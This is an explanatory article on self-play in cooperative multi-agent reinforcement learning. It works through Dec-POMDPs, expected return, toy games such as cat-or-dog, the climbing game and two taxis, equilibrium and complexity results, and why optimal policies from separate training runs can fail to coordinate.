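# Self-play as an objective for cooperative multi-agent learning: what the expected return of a joint policy does and does not guarantee

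## Cooperative tasks and how self-play scores a team

Cooperative multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents, programs that take in observations and choose actions, work as a team on one task and earn a common reward. Two robots that have to pass each other without colliding form such a team. So do the players of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share one score. Researchers usually train these teams by self-play, in which the agents play the task with one another repeatedly and a learning algorithm adjusts their behaviour so that the team earns more. This process tries to maximise the self-play objective, which is the reward a team can expect when its own members play together.

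Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that the self-play objective assumes every player will keep to the trained behaviour at test time. This may well hold for a set of robots that one company trains, sells and runs together, but it does not hold for a program that has to play with a person or with a program from another laboratory.

### What a cooperative task consists of

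The standard mathematical model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The name is easiest to read from the back. A Markov decision process describes one decision-maker in a world that moves from state to state, where the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker does not see the state, only an observation that may say something about it. "Decentralised" means that there are several decision-makers and that each one acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the parts as follows:

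- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ for the state in which an episode (one complete play of the task) begins;
- for each agent i, a finite set of actions; one action from every agent together makes a joint action, a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which returns a single number for the whole team;
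- for each agent, a finite set of observations, and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o (one for each of them) after action a has led to s′;
- a horizon H, the number of steps until the episode ends, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

In each step, all agents choose actions at the same time. The team then receives its reward, the state changes, and each agent gets a new observation. The task is cooperative because the agents share a single reward function, so none can gain at another's expense, but their separate observations make it hard.

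An agent cannot see the state, so it usually does better by using its local history, hᵢ, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Its local policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), gives the probability of each action for each local history; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Some researchers let the policy depend only on the latest observation, which makes the search much smaller, but Amato notes that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

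A joint policy π is one local policy for each agent. The probability that it assigns to a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

This product expresses the decentralisation mathematically. Agent 2's factor conditions only on h₂, so agent 2 cannot react to anything that only agent 1 has seen. The agents also cannot randomise jointly during play unless the task provides a shared source of randomness. Any coordination must be built into their policies beforehand or happen through actions and observations.

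This restriction makes the best joint policy hard to find. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and an episode lasts ten steps. Each agent can then meet 1,023 different observation histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, and the number of joint policies has more than 600 digits. Finding the best policy for a fully visible Markov decision process takes time polynomial in its size, while finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means in essence that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially. Practical methods therefore improve a joint policy gradually instead of enumerating all the possibilities.

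### The cat-or-dog game

A very small task is enough to show what the objective measures. Hu and colleagues devised it. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice moves first, then Bob sees the outcome and may guess the pet. Later papers changed the rewards, and the numbers here follow Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*:

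| Who acts | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | signal "on" or signal "off" | 0 |
| Alice | reveal the pet to Bob | −3 |
| Alice | bail out, which ends the game | 1 |
| Bob | guess the pet correctly | 10 |
| Bob | guess the pet wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | bail out | 1 |

In Hu and colleagues' original version, the team loses 5 for revealing and gets 0.5 if Bob bails out. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) keeps those two figures but gives 11 for a correct "dog" and 0.01 for switching the light on. Returns from different papers therefore cannot be compared without first checking the payoffs.

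The game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents and two steps, and each agent has a dummy action for the step when it is not their turn. The state records the pet and, after the first step, Alice's action. Alice observes the pet, and Bob observes either the signal "on", the signal "off", a cat or a dog. Alice has four actions for each of her two observations, which gives her 16 deterministic local policies. Bob has three actions for each of his four observations, which gives him 81. There are therefore 1,296 deterministic joint policies, few enough to check by hand.

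The signals "on" and "off" carry no penalty and have no built-in meaning. They help only if Alice's policy ties them to the pet and Bob's policy uses the same mapping.

### The expected return

The expected return of a joint policy, J(π), is the average total reward that the team earns when all agents follow π. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as a plain sum over the steps of the episode:

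J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The letter E stands for the average over everything that chance can decide, which includes the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the agents' own random choices. Treutlein and colleagues call the function J the self-play objective and its value for a particular π the expected return. Forkel and colleagues and Muglich and colleagues use the discounted form, in which the reward at step t counts γᵗ times its face value:

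J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The two agree when γ = 1. An endless task normally needs γ below 1 because the sum may otherwise grow without limit, but a task with a fixed horizon doesn't need discounting.

In the cat-or-dog game four joint policies are worth working out, without discounting:

- Alice signals "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, and Bob guesses accordingly. Bob is right for either pet, so J = 10.
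- Alice signals "off" for a cat and "on" for a dog, and Bob reads the signals that way round. Bob is again always right, and J = 10.
- Alice always reveals the pet and Bob names what is in view. The team pays 3 and earns 10, so J = 7.
- Alice always bails out. J = 1.

Changing the discount factor can change how policies rank as well as the scale of their returns. At γ = 0.9, Bob's correct guess is worth 9, and the returns become 9, 9, 6 and 1. At γ = 0.3, the guess is worth only 3, while the penalty for revealing stays at 3 because it falls on the first step. Revealing then returns 0, which is less than the 1 from bailing out. The discount factor is therefore part of the task's definition.

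All four policies earn the same whether the pet is a cat or a dog, so their averages hide the averaging. In general J is a sum over complete histories. A complete history, τ, lists every state, observation and action from the beginning of an episode to its end, and its probability is a long product:

P(τ | π) = b₀(s₀) × [ π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(o | s′, a) at step 0 ] × [ the same at step 1 ] × …

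(If the agents also receive an observation before their first move, as Alice does, its probability joins b₀ at the front.) Write G(τ) for the total reward along τ. Then

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × G(τ), summed over all complete histories τ.

Suppose that Alice uses the first code but slips one time in ten and sends the wrong signal, that Bob always trusts the signal, and that both pets are equally likely. Four histories have a positive probability:

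| Pet | Signal | Bob's guess | Probability | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | on | cat | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| cat | off | dog | 0.05 | −10 | −0.5 |
| dog | off | dog | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| dog | on | cat | 0.05 | −10 | −0.5 |

The products add up to J = 8. The sum also includes histories in which Alice reveals the pet or Bob bails out, but these have probability zero under this joint policy, so they contribute nothing regardless of what Bob would have done in them.

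### Where self-play comes from

The self-play objective is to find the joint policy with the highest J(π). Both the name and the procedure come from programs for competitive board games and are older than cooperative learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published by Arthur Samuel in 1959, described a checkers program that could play both sides, which Samuel found especially good early in learning. For one of the learning methods, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised how it scored positions after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring throughout each game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost too often, the program drastically changed Alpha's scoring.

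*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program in which a single neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. The weights were random at the start, so the play was too, and early games ran to hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with about 50 or 60 when people play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the position of the pieces played at a strong intermediate level. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of the field, links this success to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

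TD-Gammon is an example of reinforcement learning. In Tesauro's description, a learner receives an input, produces an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. No teacher supplies the correct action. The reward often arrives only after a long series of actions, so the learner has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Cooperative self-play works the same way, and one learning process still supplies every player. But in backgammon one side's win is the other's loss, whereas in a Dec-POMDP all players receive the same reward.

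The random initial weights depend on a seed, the number that starts the fixed procedure a computer uses to generate "random" numbers. The seed also determines the exploratory actions and the chance events in each practice episode. Two runs of the same code with the same seed should produce the same agents, apart from differences in hardware, while a run with another seed is an independent repetition of the training.

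### How training estimates the score and raises it

For any task of realistic size, nobody can write out the sum over histories, so training estimates J(π) by having the agents play N episodes under the current joint policy and averaging the N returns. The estimate is right on average but noisy. If Alice signals at random and Bob guesses at random, every episode of the cat-or-dog game returns either 10 or −10. The average of 100 episodes then typically differs from the true value of 0 by about 1, and the average of 10,000 episodes by about 0.1. Forkel and colleagues average over 5,000 games per joint policy for their reported scores.

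An estimate of J does not yet tell how to improve π. The most direct family of methods, policy gradient methods, treats J as a landscape over the policies' adjustable parameters and takes small steps uphill. The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, and it too can come from sampled episodes, thanks to a short piece of calculus. The derivative of a probability P equals P times the derivative of log P. The probability of a complete history is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, with one term for each factor. The terms for the starting state, the transitions and the observations do not contain the policies' parameters, and their derivatives vanish. What remains is

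∇J(π) = E[ Σ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Gₜ ], summed over all agents i and all steps t,

where Gₜ is the reward that the team collects from step t onwards. (Rewards from before step t drop out because the action cannot have influenced them.) The algorithm needs no knowledge of T or O. It only needs to let the agents play, record what they did and what the team earned, and then change the parameters ψ by the rule

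ψ ← ψ + α × (the sampled estimate of ∇J),

with a small step size α. Amato describes the oldest version of this, called REINFORCE, and a common refinement. Subtracting a baseline from Gₜ, for instance the return that one would expect from that situation anyway, leaves the average direction unchanged and cuts the noise.

In the cat-or-dog game, suppose Alice sees a cat and signals "on". If Bob guesses "cat", the team earns 10, and the update makes both players' choices more likely in those local histories. If Bob guesses "dog", the team loses 10, and the update makes both choices less likely, although Alice may have done nothing wrong, because the shared reward doesn't distinguish her action from Bob's.

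A reduced version shows where the steps lead. Leave out revealing and bailing, let the pets be equally likely, and let Alice signal "on" with probability p for a cat and q for a dog. Bob guesses "cat" with probability x after "on" and y after "off". Then Bob says "cat" with probability px + (1 − p)y when the pet is a cat, and with probability qx + (1 − q)y when it is a dog. The expected return is ten times the difference, which simplifies to

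J = 10 × (p − q) × (x − y).

Suppose a run starts at p = 0.55, q = 0.45, x = 0.52 and y = 0.48, where J is 0.04. The slope of J is 0.4 for p, −0.4 for q, 1 for x and −1 for y. An uphill step with α = 0.05 moves both Alice's and Bob's probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43, and J rises to about 0.2. The next step is bigger, because each agent's slopes grow with the gap between the other agent's two probabilities. The process ends at p = x = 1 and q = y = 0, the code in which "on" means cat. If the run had started from the mirror image, with 0.45 and 0.55 for Alice and 0.48 and 0.52 for Bob, it would have ended at the opposite code, with the same J of 10. At the exact midpoint, where every probability is one half, all four slopes are zero, so only randomness in the start or the sample can tip the run one way or the other. The random seed can therefore decide which code the agents learn. Forkel and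 colleagues state more generally that, with random starting parameters or noisy gradients, training can typically end in many different policies.

Hu and colleagues use Q-learning instead of policy gradients. A network learns to predict the return that will follow each action, given the agent's local history, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In ordinary self-play, the network still predicts the reward the agent earns with its current training partners.

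### Trained together, acting apart

A Dec-POMDP restricts agents to their local histories only when they act, so they can still be trained together. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) surveys methods that do this. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no agent will have later, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. After training, each agent follows its local policy using only its own observations. The idea came into machine learning from research on planning, and Amato traces it to the economics of teams in the 1950s and 1960s, when Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied organisations whose members share a goal but hold different information. In such an organisation, it is natural to make a plan for the whole group and then give each member a part of it.

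The extra help is often a centralised critic, a network that receives more information than any single agent does, such as the full state and all past actions, and predicts the team's return. Using its predictions as the baseline in the gradient rule makes the updates less noisy. The agents' policies never take the critic's extra inputs, and engineers can discard the critic after training. The agents may also share one set of weights, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so that every episode trains all of them at once.

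In many applications, agents cannot stay connected permanently because communication is slow, costly or absent, or because the rules forbid it, as they do in Hanabi. If Alice and Bob were permanently connected, a central controller could receive both their observations and have Bob name the pet that Alice sees. It would earn 10 without any code or any use of the light. The signals are useful because Alice and Bob act separately, and joint training allows them to settle on what the signals mean. During training, each agent's updates depend on how its particular partner sends or reads the signals.

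### One function for every pairing

J is defined for any set of local policies, one for each agent, regardless of where the policies came from. It therefore assigns a value to the pairing of Alice from the first code, who signals "on" for a cat, with Bob from the second, who takes "on" to mean dog. When the pet is a cat, Alice signals "on" and Bob guesses "dog". When it is a dog, Alice signals "off" and Bob guesses "cat". The team loses 10 either way, so J = −10, the worst possible return from signalling and guessing. The reduced formula gives the same value, with p − q = 1 and x − y = −1.

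The table below gives J for four Alices with three Bobs. All three Bobs name the pet correctly when Alice reveals it, and they differ only in what they do after a signal.

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob bails out after any signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice signals "on" for cat, "off" for dog | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Alice signals "off" for cat, "on" for dog | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Alice always reveals | 7 | 7 | 7 |
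| Alice always bails out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A self-play run evaluates only the entry for its current Alice and Bob, never the whole table. It samples episodes from that pair and updates both to raise their return. A run that ends in the top left corner correctly estimates a return of 10, but it provides no information about the −10 in the next column, because it never sampled an episode with that Bob. Training longer or sampling more episodes would not help, since the pair already gets the highest return the game offers.

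Hu and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with their own payoffs. They trained ten teams independently by self-play, then paired each run's Alice with every run's Bob. About half of the pairings earned 10 and the rest earned −10. The average was roughly 0, which is less than Alice could have earned by bailing out at the start.

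## What the best-scoring joint policy is guaranteed to be

Reaching the maximum of J guarantees four things, all with short proofs, although it did not protect Hu and colleagues' teams against a change of partner. Below, π* is a joint policy that maximises J in a task with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed horizon, and J* is its expected return.

### Four guarantees and their proofs

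A maximiser of J is a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own local policy while the others keep theirs. To prove this, let agent i swap πᵢ* for any other local policy πᵢ′. The team now follows (πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ), where −i means everyone except i. This is again a joint policy, and no joint policy scores above J*, so

J(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π*).

Since all agents receive the same reward, agent i has gained nothing. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this point to Marschak and Radner's book on teams and calls it obvious. The same proof applies when several agents change their policies at once, because the result is still a joint policy. A maximiser therefore has a stronger guarantee than an ordinary equilibrium, which only rules out gains from one agent changing alone.

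In other words, each πᵢ* is a best response to π*₋ᵢ, meaning that no other policy gets a higher expected return with those partners. The inequality has the same partners on both sides, so it doesn't constrain the return with different partners. For example, the Alice who signals "on" for a cat is a best response to the Bob who reads "on" as cat, but she gets the lowest return in the earlier table with the Bob who reads it as dog.

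At least one maximiser is deterministic. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove this with a result from game theory: an agent that randomises at every step behaves exactly like one that draws a complete deterministic policy before the episode, with suitable probabilities, and then sticks to it. The return of any randomised joint policy is therefore a weighted average over deterministic joint policies δ,

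J(π) = Σ P(δ) × J(δ),

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The Alice who sends the wrong signal one time in ten is an example. She acts like someone who draws a fully correct code with probability 0.81, a code that is wrong for one of the two pets with probability 0.18, and a fully reversed code with probability 0.01. With a trusting Bob these earn 10, 0 and −10, which averages to the 8 found earlier. A coin that both agents could see would not raise the maximum either, since it would also only mix joint policies.

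No pairing of agents can have an expected return above J*. This holds even if the agents come from different training runs or one partner is a person, because their local policies still form a joint policy. It assumes that the partner has only the information the task provides. A Hanabi player who could see their own cards would be playing a different, easier game, so the bound would not apply.

The ceiling on expected return is the true maximum over joint policies, and a training run may have stopped below it. Suppose two runs learn the same signalling code. One produces a perfect Alice and a Bob who misreads one signal in ten, and the other produces an Alice who makes a mistake one time in ten and a perfect Bob. Each team scores 8 in self-play, but the perfect Alice and the perfect Bob score 10 together, so agents from different runs can outscore both original teams.

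If the whole team is deployed together in the environment it trained in, J(π) is its expected performance there. This follows from the definition and holds for any joint policy, including a bad one. It requires that the policies stay fixed, that the probabilities of starting states, transitions and observations do not change, and that the reward function measures what the owner cares about. J(π) is only an average, so a team with J = 8 in the cat-or-dog game may earn 10 in each of nine episodes and lose 10 in the tenth.

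### Equilibria that pay badly

Every joint policy that maximises expected return is an equilibrium, but some equilibria have lower returns. In the cat-or-dog game, suppose Bob bails out after any signal and names the pet only if he sees it. Alice's best reply is to reveal the pet, which gives an equilibrium with a return of 7. The return is only 1 in another equilibrium, where Alice bails out and Bob would bail out whatever he observed. Alice cannot do better against that policy, and since Bob never gets to act, he cannot improve the return by changing it.

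Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised a game with a more stubborn trap, the climbing game. Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions at the same time, once, and share the payoff:

| | B plays b₀ | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

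The best joint action is (a₀, b₀), with a return of 11. But (a₁, b₁), with a return of 7, is also an equilibrium, because the return falls to −30 or 6 if only A switches, and to −30 or 0 if only B does. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts seven equilibria in this game, including those with randomised policies.

Alternating maximisation, which Oliehoek and colleagues describe in their survey of planning methods, searches for good joint policies by improving one agent's policy at a time. It fixes all agents but one, computes that agent's best response, then moves on to the next agent. It stops when no agent can improve the return by changing only its own policy. In the climbing game, suppose the search starts at (a₂, b₂), where the return is 5, and B moves first. B switches to b₁, which raises the return to 6. A then switches to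 a₁, which raises it to 7, and the search stops. When B moves first, the search reaches 11 only if A starts at a₀.

Agents that learn by trial and error have an added difficulty, because early in training their partner acts more or less at random. Against a B who picks each action equally often, a₀ earns −6.3 on average, a₁ earns −7.7 and a₂ earns 3.7. A therefore learns to prefer a₂, and B learns to prefer b₂ for the same reason. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this outcome for two training methods, each run 50 times. One method gave each agent its own critic, and the other used a central critic that saw both agents' actions. The paper shows that the central critic did not help because, on average, both methods give the policies the same gradient. The pair (a₂, b₂) isn't an equilibrium, since B could gain 1 by moving to b₁. The agents presumably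 stayed there because they had almost stopped trying other actions by then.

How often learners fall into such a trap depends on how heavily a failed attempt is penalized. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the team is penalized if the agents aim for different rewards of 10. If the penalty is 100 and the partner acts at random, an action that could lead to 10 averages −30, while the safe action averages about 0.7. In 100 trials per penalty size, Claus and Boutilier found that agents reached a reward of 10 less often as the penalty grew.

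An equilibrium can fall short of the best joint policy by any amount. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example in which two agents repeat a game forever. Restated in rewards, the team gets −a per round if both choose action 1, +a if both choose action 2, and −(a + 1) if they differ. Always choosing action 1 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward by 1. This equilibrium falls short of the best policy by 2a in every round, or 2a/(1 − γ) in total with discount factor γ. For a = 50 and γ = 0.99, the total shortfall is 10,000.

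### How hard it is to find the maximum

A method that always found the maximum would avoid these traps, but finding it is hard in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) considers the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with a horizon shorter than its number of states has a joint policy with an expected return of at least a given number K. It proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents.

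NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution may be exponentially long, as a joint policy can be, because it has to list an action for every local history. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, so none is harder.

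The proof of hardness uses a puzzle in which the task is to cover a large square grid with tiles of given types so that neighbouring tiles match and a particular tile lies in the corner. Bernstein and colleagues turn this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position without knowing the other's. The team gets 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 if they could not. Because any pair of positions may come up, the agents can be sure of 0 only if their policies contain the same complete and correct tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, choosing two positions takes only 40 steps, one binary digit each, but the tiling has more than a million entries. A single controller who saw both positions could choose two tiles that fit each other without a consistent plan for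 the whole grid.

It follows that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, since NEXP provably contains problems outside polynomial time. For many other hard problems, the same conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture. The doubly exponential worst case mentioned earlier is also most likely unavoidable. A single agent with partial observations has an easier problem, which exact algorithms solve in exponential time. If the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

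Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a proof that approximating the best return is as hard in the worst case as finding an optimal policy. But they identify classes of tasks that are much easier. If each agent's moves and observations are independent of the other's and the team reward is the sum of a separate reward for each agent, the problem splits into ordinary one-agent problems.

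Researchers can also compute the optimal joint policy for small tasks. In the decentralised tiger problem, two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen, with an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. Oliehoek and colleagues report an optimal return of 4.80 over four steps. A planner with a cruder estimate of future rewards produced a policy worth only 3.19, because its estimate for opening a door at the third step was too high. They could measure this loss because they knew the optimum. Researchers have not computed the optimum for most of the tasks on which they train neural networks.

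### What gradient methods can promise

Policy gradient training, the uphill method of the previous section, is designed to find a local optimum, a point from which no small change raises J. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) showed that agents that each follow the gradient for their own parameters take the same steps as a central program that adjusts all the parameters. Central control of the updates therefore has no advantage here, and it does not help the team escape a local optimum.

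The climbing game shows how firmly such an optimum can hold. Start at (a₁, b₁) and let both agents move a share ε of their probability to a₀ and b₀. Both stay with probability (1 − ε)², exactly one moves with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and both move with probability ε², so

J = 7(1 − ε)² − 30 × 2ε(1 − ε) + 11ε² = 7 − 74ε + 78ε².

For small ε the loss of 74ε dominates. As ε grows, J falls to almost −11 and does not get back above 7 until ε exceeds about 0.95. The agents would have to abandon their old actions almost completely, and at the same time, before the change improved the return. Any deterministic equilibrium in which every solo change lowers the return is also a local optimum, because solo changes happen with a probability proportional to ε and joint ones with a probability proportional to ε² or a higher power of ε.

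A local optimum need not be an equilibrium if a policy's parameters restrict how it can change. Peshkin and colleagues construct a case in which one agent could raise the expected return by changing its single parameter a lot, but every small change lowers it. This cannot happen when an agent can shift a little probability directly to any complete plan, because the expected return is then linear in the agent's own probabilities. If switching completely to a better plan raises the return, so does a 1% chance of switching.

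This simple argument fails when the agents share one policy, as they often do in practice, because changing one agent's policy then changes every agent's. Emmons and colleagues prove that the conclusion still holds for symmetric strategies in games with a common payoff. Strategies are symmetric when players who are interchangeable in the game all use the same, possibly randomised, strategy. Any local optimum among symmetric strategies is a global Nash equilibrium, which means that no single player can gain by any change, however large.

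The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared strategy is a local optimum, but one player could gain g by switching to some action. Now suppose all n interchangeable players each switch to that action with a small probability p. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about np, and by symmetry it does not matter which one, so these cases add about npg to the payoff. The chance that two or more switch is proportional to p², so those cases reduce the payoff by at most a constant times p². For small enough p, the gain is larger than the loss, so this small symmetric change improves the shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that it was a local optimum.

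The result still holds approximately when the players' payoffs differ slightly from the common one. If they differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Emmons and colleagues point out a gap between the theorem and practice for trained networks. The theorem allows a small probability of switching to a whole new plan for the episode, whereas a network usually adjusts its action probabilities step by step. Researchers also may have no way to check how close the network has come to a local optimum.

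### The two-taxi game

Emmons and colleagues illustrate both the theorem and its limits with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. If the taxis choose different trips, the team earns 2. If they choose the same trip, one group is left standing and the team earns 1. Let Auto choose work with probability p and Mobile with probability q. Then

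J = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

If the taxis can have separate policies, the maximum of J is 2, reached when one always takes the work trip and the other always goes home. If both run the same program and nothing distinguishes them, p must equal q, and J becomes 1 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 1.5 when p = ½. The best shared policy is therefore to toss a coin, while either deterministic shared policy gives only 1. The guarantee that some deterministic joint policy is optimal assumes that each agent can have its own policy.

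The coin toss is an equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees. With q = ½ the formula gives 1.5 for every p, so Auto gains nothing by changing alone, and neither does Mobile. Retraining only one taxi would therefore leave the score unchanged. But if Auto moves to p = 0.6 and Mobile to q = 0.4, J rises to 1.52, and it keeps rising as the two move apart, up to 2. The coin toss is thus a maximum of J when p and q stay equal, but a minimum when they change in opposite directions.

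This makes it unstable. If Auto drifts to p = 0.51, Mobile does strictly better by always driving home. A learner that updates the two taxis separately can then reach the better outcome. If both taxis instead shift in the same direction, for instance because each owner thinks the work trip is neglected, the payoff falls towards 1. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain games with ties, a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic.

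To see how common the unstable kind is, they generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and kept the best of 20 optimisation attempts on each game. When the payoffs were random, the best symmetric strategy involved randomising, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the number of players and actions. In games built so that everyone choosing the same action pays best, the best symmetric strategy never involved randomising. Many cooperative tasks need a division of labour, so the random games are probably the more representative of the two.

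### From a high score to a good teammate

A developer who sees a high self-play score may conclude that the agent will work well with somebody new. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The optimiser came close to the maximum, so J(π) is near J*.
2. The new partner's policy fits the agent's own. In the situations that arose in training, the partner acts, and reads the agent's actions, in a way that works with it.
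3. The new partner leads the agent into familiar situations, the ones in which training shaped its choices.

If all three hold, the new team should score about as much as the old one. The theorems describe a maximiser, but they do not show that training comes close to one, and for gradient methods they guarantee at most a local optimum. Sometimes a measurement can show that training reached the maximum. For example, no episode of the cat-or-dog game can return more than 10, so a team that averages 10 has reached J*. Where no such limit is known, even the best score on record may be far below the maximum.

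The equilibrium theorem guarantees only that each agent's policy in π* is a best response to the other policies in π*. A new partner may come from an equally good team and still coordinate badly, because a task can have several optimal joint policies whose parts do not work together when mixed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly notes that treating the team as a single planner preserves the best value but loses the information about which of several optimal actions each agent will choose.

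No theorem guarantees that an agent will face familiar situations with a new partner, unless that partner acts like the old one. Histories with probability zero under π* add nothing to J, so a joint policy that maximises J may prescribe any action in them, including a terrible one. The equilibrium property does not rule this out. A bad response to an unexpected move can even help sustain an equilibrium. For example, if Bob bails out after every signal, Alice has no reason to send one.

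## Why several best joint policies can exist and not mix

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, it does not matter which optimal opponent a player trained against. When the players share a reward, an agent may do badly with a partner from another team, even if both teams' joint policies are optimal.

### Interchangeable strategies in zero-sum games

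Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable. This means that one can take any two equilibria, give each player their strategy from either one, and get an equilibrium again. Every two-player zero-sum game is solvable in this sense. To see why, let u(a, b) be player 1's expected payoff, so that player 2 gets −u(a, b), and let (a, b) and (a′, b′) be two equilibria. Then

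u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≥ u(a′, b′).

The left inequality holds because a is a best response to b. The right one holds because b′ is a best response to a′, and for player 2 a best response makes u as small as possible. The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives

u(a′, b′) ≥ u(a, b′) ≥ u(a, b).

Together, the two lines force all four payoffs to equal the same value, v. In the mixed pair (a′, b), player 1 cannot get more than v against b, because the best response a gets only v. Player 2 cannot push u below v against a′, because the best response b′ does not. The mixed pair is therefore also an equilibrium. Treutlein and colleagues note that this applies to optimal opponents. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, one optimal strategy may earn more than another, though none averages less than v.

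With a shared reward, player 2 wants u to be as large as possible, and the right inequality turns round:

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) ≤ u(a′, b′).

The mixed pair's return now has two upper bounds and no lower bound. If both equilibria maximise J, they have the same value, J*, but the mixed pair can fall below J* by any amount. Nash gives an example of such a game, in which two players each get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. He labels the game "unsolvable". It has one equilibrium for each of the two ways to match, and a third in which both players toss a fair coin and average −4.5.

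A shared reward doesn't always cause this problem. When a task splits into separate one-agent problems, as in some of Goldman and Zilberstein's cases, each agent's best policy is best with every partner.

### Symmetries make copies of an optimum

Many tasks have several optima because they have a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define a symmetry φ as a set of bijections, one on the states, one on the actions and one on the observations. A bijection pairs every item with exactly one item of the same set, so it only shuffles labels. For all states, actions and observations, φ must satisfy

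T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a),

O(φ(o) | φ(s′), φ(a)) = O(o | s′, a),

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a).

Treutlein and colleagues also require that φ leave the probabilities of the starting states unchanged. Forkel and colleagues allow each agent its own bijections for actions and observations, which is necessary in the cat-or-dog game because Alice and Bob have different roles.

If both pets are equally likely, that game has two basic symmetries. One swaps "on" and "off", both as Alice's actions and as Bob's observations. The other swaps cat and dog in the state, in what the players see and in Bob's guesses. If cats were more common than dogs, swapping the signals would still be a symmetry, but swapping the pets would not.

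A symmetry also turns one joint policy into another. The relabelled policy φ(π) takes the relabelled action in the relabelled history with the original probability:

φ(π)ᵢ(φ(aᵢ) | φ(hᵢ)) = πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ).

Swapping the signals turns the code where "on" means cat into the code where "on" means dog. Swapping the pets does the same, and swapping both gives back the original code.

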